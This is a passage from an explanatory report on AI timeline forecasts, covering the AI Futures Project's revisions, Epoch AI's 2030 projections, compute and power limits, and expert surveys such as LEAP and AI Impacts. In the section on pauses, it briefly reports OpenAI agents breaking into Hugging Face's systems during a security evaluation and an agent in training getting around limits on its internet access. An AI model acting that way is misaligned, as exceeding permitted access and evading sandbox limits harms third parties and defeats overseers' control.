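The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By December the group had rebuilt its model, and its dates for full automation of coding were three to five years later. Most of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and only a little came from new data. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group's new date for superintelligence was 2034.

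Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) revised the forecasts again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moving Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's newer measurements. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, a judgment he based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement. On the straight-line table above, the two changes together move the date from February 2031 to April 2029, with the shorter required horizon accounting for roughly six months of the difference.

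The August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, whose personal forecast appeared for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His version of the model gave 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, which he thought too confident. The AI Futures Project had published no newer forecast by late November.

These reversals are some evidence that the method is unreliable, but forecasters should also revise their estimates when new evidence arrives. The changes have mostly stayed well inside their stated ranges. Lifland's 80% range in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year shift in his median was small by comparison. But a range that wide is consistent both with an automated coder arriving in 2028 and with none existing in 2040.

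### The authors' grades for their own predictions

Errors in a detailed scenario can show up early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of their scenario with what happened. They calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

They then averaged the results within each category and combined the categories, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%. A plain average of all fifteen predictions would have given 75%, but they preferred the lower result because seven of the predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated that average.

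The accuracy of the individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the authors had expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, largely because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of the scenario. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that the low mark therefore reflected this correction more than a slow rate of change.

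In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. The AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the scenario's pace it would take 49 months, arriving in May 2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for this it forecasts superintelligence in mid-2030.

By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may be because the authors had dropped old predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They also recorded clear failures. In the story, China merges its AI companies into one state-led project in mid-2026, but as far as they could tell, nothing like this had happened.

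The forecast's central trajectory puts the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of this month, December 2026. If the horizon had doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's four hours in April, it would have reached about 16 hours by now. METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long, but reaching 120 hours would have required much faster progress than the recent trend.

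### The laboratories' own dates

AI companies have set dates of their own for automated research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide what to study. The 2028 goal is harder to check because a researcher's job includes choosing the question, and OpenAI's success rates so far are for questions its staff had already chosen.

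Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In a 2024 essay he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Late 2026 models have not met Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary office employee. This does not refute Amodei's forecast, because he gave 2026 as the earliest date and did not say how likely it was.

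In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by the end of 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The condition of no human involvement is stricter than OpenAI's goal and much stricter than Kokotajlo's automated coder, so Clark expects more than OpenAI or Kokotajlo does by about the same date.

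These companies need investors, customers and recruits, who are easier to attract if they expect the technology to become far more powerful soon. But the companies also see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders can't. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the companies' forecasts a little weight for that reason. They argue that if nobody inside the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it happening by then.

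### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Every forecast in this group depends on better AI speeding up AI research, which in turn improves AI. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if that 26% of the work had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, Anthropic's research would have gone only about a third faster. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's later estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is too uncertain to settle whether one occurred.

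Naam objects that even a real acceleration need not come from AI, since spending has grown too. The AI Futures Project's model answers this in principle by counting computing power and human labour separately and letting their growth slow. But the project still has to estimate how much of today's speed is due to AI, and it has revised this estimate more than any other.

Evidence on research taste is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November tests, in which models failed to design useful evaluations, suggest the opposite. The results may differ because only the first test had right answers. If so, the scenario's first step, from assistance to automated coding, has much better support than its second, from coding to research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly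 Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, makes a similar distinction. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research but much less understanding of how far that would accelerate AI.

### From software to factories

Superintelligent software would still need people or robots to do physical work. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems design robots, companies convert existing factories to build them, and human workers follow the systems' instructions until there are enough robots to replace them.

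The research organisation Forethought calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion and divides it into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise output quickly because it needs no new machines. For example, a warehouse worker with an earpiece and a camera could get expert guidance on an unfamiliar repair. Next, robots replace the workers, so that factories can build the robots and machines for more factories. Eventually, manufacturing at a microscopic scale makes this copying even faster.

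The second stage grows exponentially only if the whole system can copy itself. If a country had a million capable robots in 2028, and robots and factories together could double every year, it would have four million robots in 2030 and about a billion in 2038. Even on those generous assumptions, robots would not transform the economy until the 2030s, so a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 does not imply robots in most homes or workplaces by then.

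Sceptics doubt that a yearly doubling is possible, because a robot factory needs motors, chips, copper, machine tools and electricity, as well as land and permits. The slowest of these to arrive limits growth. If a new plant can make robots within a month but waits two years for a grid connection, better robot designs will not help much. Superintelligent planners could look for substitutes and use existing plants better, but they could not skip every physical test or make concrete set instantly. A yearly doubling would also require robots more dexterous than any that exist today.

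The AI Futures Project's model does not cover the automation of chip research or of factories. Lifland accounts for both by using his judgment to shorten his estimate of the time from automated coding to superintelligence, because he thinks even a year might be long enough for them to matter.

### Pauses and the condition of no slowdown

The 2025 forecast applied only if neither governments nor companies deliberately slowed AI down. The group was less consistent afterwards. Lifland and colleagues admit that some of them were forecasting what would actually happen, while others were assuming no slowdown. Since August 2026, all their dates have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as technically feasible.

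That condition has already partly failed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then halted some of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. This pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

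These pauses probably caused little direct delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after announcing the wider pause. In the table of horizons, lengthening the doubling time from four months to 5.5 delays the date for a one-year requirement by 13 months, much more than a few weeks without training would.

A longer pause would make forecasts harder to test, and Kokotajlo wants one. In July his group proposed slowing research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments adopted the plan, superintelligence in 2040 would not be evidence for or against a forecast of 2030 that assumed no slowdown, since nobody would know what unrestricted research could have achieved. Partial pauses cause a milder form of this problem. They slow the growth of time horizons, uplift and revenue, and a forecaster who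 fits a curve to those figures may mistake a decision to wait for a technical limit.

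## Epoch AI: extending measured trends to 2030

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes a simpler approach. It leaves that speed-up out, extends the trends that researchers have already measured, and describes in detail what they imply for 2030. Google DeepMind commissioned the study, and Epoch AI published it in September 2025.

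Epoch AI forecasts a minimum set of tasks that AI will be able to do by 2030 if companies keep using more computing power. It gives no date for AGI, by which it means AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Its forecasts are mainly about capability, and it expects deployment and economic effects to come later, in some fields much later.

Epoch AI first projects the inputs to AI: computing power, money, data, chips and electricity. It then looks for anything likely to stop each trend before 2030 and, if it finds nothing convincing, assumes the trend will continue. Finally, it extrapolates scores on benchmarks where AI is already improving.

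For the last step, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, then fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time. The curve climbs slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. If models have barely begun to improve on a benchmark, there is almost no curve to fit. The method therefore cannot predict when AI will be able to do tasks that it cannot yet do at all, a limitation that turned out to matter in mathematics.

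### The inputs and what might stop them

| Input | Growth per year | Projection for 2030 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest model | 4–5 times | 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times the 2025 level | Whether investment continues |
| Cost of the largest training cluster | 1.9 times | Over $100 billion | Whether AI earns enough to justify it |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Public human-written text used up; other data in its place | Whether the other data is as useful |
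| Total installed AI chips | 2.3 times | Equivalent to 600 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) | Chip production |
| Electricity for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts | Power supply after 2028 |

Epoch AI's first projection, a thousandfold increase in computing power, matches fourfold growth every year for five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Fivefold annual growth would give a 3,125-fold increase, so the projection is at the low end of Epoch AI's own range.

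The same arithmetic shows how long the trend could last. In 2025 a single large training run used about 2.5% of the world's leading AI chips while it was running. If the run grows fourfold each year and the stock of chips only 2.3-fold, the share that one run needs after five years is

2.5% × (4 / 2.3)⁵ ≈ 40%

At fivefold annual growth, the share would be about 120%, which is impossible. Longer training runs would help, but Epoch AI expects their length to level off because a longer run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Even the fourfold trend would require every chip by about 2032. Both trends can therefore continue to 2030, but not for long afterwards.

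Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty. The technical problems look solvable through 2030, but companies will pay to solve them only while larger models keep improving and customers keep buying. In 2025 the evidence was favourable. AI companies' revenue was growing about threefold a year, and if that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Developers' spending plans already matched the trend through 2028.

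Data is a less obvious constraint. By about 2027, companies could use up the public text that people have written. Images, video and audio might expand the supply tenfold, although nobody knows how much they would improve the most valuable skills. Models can also produce their own training data. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the next model on the correct attempts. This works best for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

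Almost no single power plant can meet a demand of 10 gigawatts. Companies could spread a training run over several sites, or build solar farms with batteries and gas plants that need no grid connection. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the study, concludes that power is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028 and that the problem seems solvable after that.

The figures for AI's total electricity use are less reliable. The full study gives AI's share of world demand in 2030 as 1.2% in some places and 2.4% in another. The higher figure assumes that AI used 10 terawatt-hours in 2023 and that its use doubles every year, reaching 640 in 2030. But 640 is the result of six doublings, and there are seven years between 2023 and 2030. A seventh doubling would give 1,280 terawatt-hours, or nearly 5%.

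### Forecasts for four fields

In software engineering, Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026. The benchmark consists of real bugs in published software, and a fix counts as correct if the program then passes a set of prepared tests. The best score when Epoch AI made the forecast was around 70%. It expected models to solve RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about eight hours each, in 2027. Nobody knows the highest possible score on RE-Bench, so Epoch AI had to choose a level to count as perfect. It predicted that by 2030 AI would fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own.

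The mathematics forecast used FrontierMath, a set of problems up to expert level whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI thought models could solve it as early as 2027. It forecast that by 2030 they would help mathematicians turn rough arguments into formal proofs that software can verify. No benchmark measured whether AI could prove an important new theorem by itself, so Epoch AI said only that this might plausibly happen before 2030.

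Epoch AI used two main tests for molecular biology. PoseBusters tests whether a system can predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein, and Epoch AI expected models to solve it within a few years. ProtocolQA contains questions about laboratory procedures, which models had to answer without multiple-choice options. Epoch AI expected models to solve it by 2030, with large uncertainty. Predicting whether any two proteins will interact looked harder, because existing systems predict many interactions that do not occur.

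AI weather models already matched or beat the best conventional ones at ranges from hours to weeks. They could be 10–30% more accurate on variables such as temperature and wind. Epoch AI expected better predictions of rare events, such as hurricanes, but it did not set a score or a date, so its forecast about weather prediction is the hardest of the four to check.

### From benchmark scores to useful work

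Nearly all SWE-bench problems require changes to only one or two files, and each comes with a test that checks whether the fix works. Programmers also have to find out what the customer wants, agree on a design with colleagues and decide whether the result is good enough. Epoch AI concludes that solving a benchmark shows real progress on the underlying skill, though AI may still be far from mastering it.

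Epoch AI identifies four obstacles that can keep a high-scoring system from being widely used: unreliable results, the effort of reorganising work around the system, cost, and a shortage of specialist data. It is least concerned about cost, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. Reliability matters most where mistakes are serious and hard to notice. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a biologist may need months in the laboratory to discover that a prediction was wrong.

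Drug development shows how long the delay can be. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so nearly all the drugs that regulators approve in 2030 were already in trials in 2025. AI could make the early search for drugs much faster by 2030 without any patient having yet received a drug found that way.

Epoch AI's estimate of the benefit to researchers is modest compared with its technical forecasts. It expects AI assistants to raise productivity on desk-based tasks by at least 10–20%, based on trials with programmers. Six of the seven studies it considered found gains of 20–70%, but the most rigorous one, METR's trial of open-source developers, found a slowdown of about 20%.

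Epoch AI estimates that GDP would rise by 1–2% if AI doubled output on a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely, and by 6–10% if it doubled output on half of them. Remote tasks make up about 34% of work tasks in the United States. The gains are limited because tasks depend on one another. A software company that writes twice as much code with the same sales staff will probably not sell twice as much. The model does not predict when the gains would arrive. They could come years after the technology, as online sales came years after the investment boom of the 1990s.

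Epoch AI makes no forecast for robots. It leaves laboratory robots out of its biology forecast and expects physical research to advance less than digital research by 2030. Its curves therefore can't be used to estimate when a robot will be able to run an experiment or clean a kitchen. If robots improved quickly, the biology forecasts could prove too cautious, since laboratory work is one of the main bottlenecks.

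### How the projections compare with 2026

Mathematics scores rose faster than forecast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a forecast of even slower progress. In August 2025, its author expected FrontierMath scores of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

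FrontierMath had flaws that make the exact pace uncertain. In June 2026, Epoch AI published corrections that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so older and newer scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to most of it, which raises the suspicion that its models had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found little sign of one. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. The samples were too small for either difference to mean much.

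Results on unsolved problems are better evidence, because no answer exists for a model to memorise. Epoch AI now keeps a list of 50 such problems, and by September 2026 AI had solved six. OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved more than 100 open problems. A year earlier, Epoch AI had used proving a substantial new theorem as its example of a task on which larger models had shown little improvement. Its curves did not forecast this change, because there had been no scores to extend.

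The SWE-bench forecast is hard to judge right or wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 problems it had examined because models often failed them. At least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct fixes, which is about 82 problems, or one in six of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model could therefore fix every problem correctly and still score well below 100%, or get a higher score partly from memory. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

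AI revenue and computing capacity have grown faster than Epoch AI projected. According to 80,000 Hours, revenue from the most advanced AI grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year. Epoch AI had assumed threefold growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings up to early December, shows computing capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year, rather than the projected 2.3-fold. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

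Epoch AI projects that the largest training cluster in 2030 will cost more than $100 billion. That looks less extreme than it did in 2025, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Their total also includes buildings and equipment unrelated to training AI.

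Power is at least keeping up. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest data center's capacity grew 2.1-fold a year from there, it would reach 10 gigawatts in late 2029. But a data center also does work other than training, and its capacity does not measure the power any single training run uses.

Epoch AI had warned that useful work would lag behind benchmark scores, and the results on its own office tasks bore this out.

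### Why the inputs may run short around 2030

80,000 Hours accepts that present trends can continue until at least 2028 but argues that they cannot continue much beyond 2030. It concludes that AGI, which it defines as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, will probably either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer.

TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Their number has grown quickly partly because TSMC has shifted production capacity from mobile phone chips to AI chips, which now account for around half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, TSMC will have little capacity left to shift, and growth will depend on new factories. These need lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones.

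80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with the recent factor of three. A ninefold increase would then take almost five years instead of two.

Electricity could become a constraint at about the same time. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need about 40% unless they became more efficient. The supply of researchers is also limited. New ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the field cannot keep recruiting at that rate for long.

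Progress could also slow before chips run short. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly because it began as a tiny share of training computing power. It now uses most of that power, so it can grow only as fast as the total. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours lists among the sceptics about AGI before 2030, expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays.

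High revenue could loosen some of these limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and customers with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more factories. But TSMC would still need time to build the factories and ASML to make the machines, and investors would have to commit the money several years in advance.

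Better algorithms are a more serious challenge to the argument. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. If companies also use four times as much computing power in training each year, "effective" computing power grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. A shortage of chips affects only the first factor directly. If *C* is the yearly growth in computing power and *E* the yearly gain in efficiency, the progress that now takes two years would take

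2 × ln 12 / ln(*C* × *E*) years

| Growth in computing power (*C*) | Gain in efficiency (*E*) | Effective growth per year | Time for two years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 years |
| 1.56 | 3 | 4.7 | 3.2 years |
| 1.56 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.8 years |

If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the chip shortage would delay AGI but not come close to stopping progress. A system due in 2032 on the old trend might arrive in 2034. The slowdown becomes severe only if efficiency also improves more slowly. 80,000 Hours expects this because researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and it estimates that two years' progress would then take five to seven years. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that new algorithms depend on growth in computing power, but it treats this as a key uncertainty.

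AI systems could prevent the slowdown by doing more of the research themselves. To offset the chip shortage completely, efficiency would have to improve about 7.7-fold a year instead of threefold, so algorithmic progress would have to be nearly twice as fast. METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic was an acceleration of about that size from all causes combined.

80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including decades of slower change. It warns that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. The shortage of inputs implies that if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, the yearly chance of it arriving will probably start to fall, but the shortage does not in itself make AGI by 2030 likely.

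## Expert panels and surveys

80,000 Hours' odds are one organisation's judgment, which it says can change a lot overnight. Surveys collect answers to the same questions from hundreds of people, which averages out individual moods and shows how much respondents disagree. Most of the experts who answer expect slower progress than the AI Futures Project or the AI laboratories do, but they have often underestimated AI's test scores.

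### Who answers the questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one, 119 were policy specialists, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics.

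Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The scoring rules are meant to give experts the best expected score when they report what they believe. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An expert who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% instead, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

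In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants explained their reasoning to one another and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The AI Impacts surveys have more respondents but require less effort from each. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all researchers who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. These researchers know the technology well but may have no special skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts did not reward them for accuracy.

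People who agree to answer such surveys may differ from those who refuse. Roughly 7% of LEAP's pool of about 4,000 candidates took part. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of the people the institute had first set out to reach. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of that original target group. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and found that the main results hardly changed. But weighting cannot correct for differences between those who took part and those who refused within the same group. If the laboratory employees who refused expect faster progress than those who accepted, for example, the weighted results will still understate how fast laboratory employees expect progress to be.

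### What LEAP's experts expect by 2030

| Question | Level when the experts answered | Experts' median for 2030 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 19% | 75% | Capability |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | About 4% | 18% | Deployment |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 20% | Deployment |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% | Deployment |
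| Change in white-collar jobs since January 2025 | Past trend implies +6.8% | +2% | Economic effect |

The forecast for work hours started from a figure that was too low. The institute told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same study put the share for November 2024 at about 4.1%. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* lists the experts' medians as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. The panel thus expected AI use in 2025 to be about what it had already been in 2024. Experts who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth from 2% would have answered 37% had they started from 4.1%.

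Even if people used AI in 18% of work hours, the economic effect would not necessarily be large. If AI made them 20% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by about 3.6%. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave a median forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more.

If AI's share of electricity rises sevenfold over about five years, it grows by roughly 48% a year. If the share instead doubled every year, the rate Epoch AI assumed for AI's electricity use worldwide, it would go from 1% to 32%. So the typical expert expected either a marked slowdown in data center construction or large gains in efficiency.

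The question about driverless cars counts only vehicles that need no human intervention while driving themselves, though they may be limited to certain areas or conditions. The starting share was 0.27%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), so a 20% share would be about 74 times as high. The public's median was 12%. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' ranges into one, the middle half ran from 7% to 46%. About half of that spread came from disagreement among experts, and the rest came from the uncertainty each expert expressed. The combined forecast for 2027 has a median of about 7%, which will provide an early check.

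### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP also described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each as the best match for reality.

| Scenario | AI at the end of 2030 | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | A capable assistant that does not replace people; it can do fairly standard jobs in homes and factories | 28% |
| Moderate | An effective collaborator | 49% (the remainder) |
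| Rapid | Matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks | 23% |

InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* adds that robots in the rapid scenario can get around any home or factory. This is a much higher standard than fast software progress, and a forecaster could expect excellent AI mathematicians by 2030 without expecting such robots.

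The institute at first presented the percentages as the chance of each scenario. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, pointed out that the question asked only for the best match. A person can choose "slow" while expecting even less progress than that scenario describes. The institute agreed to correct its wording.

The same reader noted that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If an expert is certain that 2030 will resemble the moderate scenario but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, her answer for "rapid" is 20%, although she gives rapid progress no chance. The predicted share and the probability can also be close. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it does not, her answer should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 5% ≈ 25%. The published average does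 not show which kind of reasoning the experts used.

The reader mainly objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious, because it includes robots that do ordinary housework. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots could do in 2026, found that companies had deployed robots commercially for navigation but not for most household or industrial tasks. A member of the LEAP team replied that "slow" also covers slower worlds and that the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities. This defence is reasonable, but it means the 28% cannot be taken as a forecast for household robots.

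A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters that LEAP recruits from, so it has an interest in how people see them.

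The Forecasting Research Institute later asked experts to forecast growth and health under these scenarios. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey from June and July 2026, in which the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress to 2030 was rapid, compared with a recent average of about 2%. In a separate survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the rapid scenario to economists. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 3.5%, according to InvestmentNews.

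These numbers are modest for a world in which AI outperforms the best people in most fields by 2030. One LEAP panelist, like Epoch AI, expected the work that AI cannot do to hold back the rest, and compared the economy to shipping, where a blockage in the Suez Canal costs more when ships carry more cargo.

### What a median of 2050 means

LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system that people can buy and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025.

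This standard is stricter than Kurzweil's, because one occupation in which very good professionals still beat the machine is enough to fail it.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. To remove the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, multiply by the 80%:

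| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057.

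The calculation is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. Three invented experts show how far off the result can be:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three experts' own overall chances is 24%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low instead. An exact figure would require multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median. The event is also defined by panelists agreeing that a system meets the definition, which could happen some time after the first such system appears.

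### Two AI Impacts questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. Both questions were about capability, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

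Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of researchers is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

The wording probably explains most of the difference. "Every task" may make respondents think of separate skills that a machine could learn one by one. "Every occupation" may make them think of a nurse, a judge or a priest, and one job that seems impossible to automate is enough to push the date back by decades. The researchers who answered about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have answered whether people would let machines do a job rather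 than whether machines could do it. Nobody has shown how much each of these factors contributed.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is larger than the change in either date between surveys. The previous year's survey gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions when describing the results. The median expert then gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Quoting only the 2047 date as the view of AI researchers hides this disagreement and the effect of the wording.

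Respondents' backgrounds can affect forecasts, as can the wording of questions. In *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked experts in Britain and Japan how much housework machines could take over. On average, they thought that within ten years machines could save 39% of the time people spend on a domestic task. The Japanese men were notably more pessimistic. Lehdonvirta and colleagues link this to the unequal division of housework in Japan, which may have left most of these men with little experience of the chores they were assessing.

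### How accurate the forecasts have been

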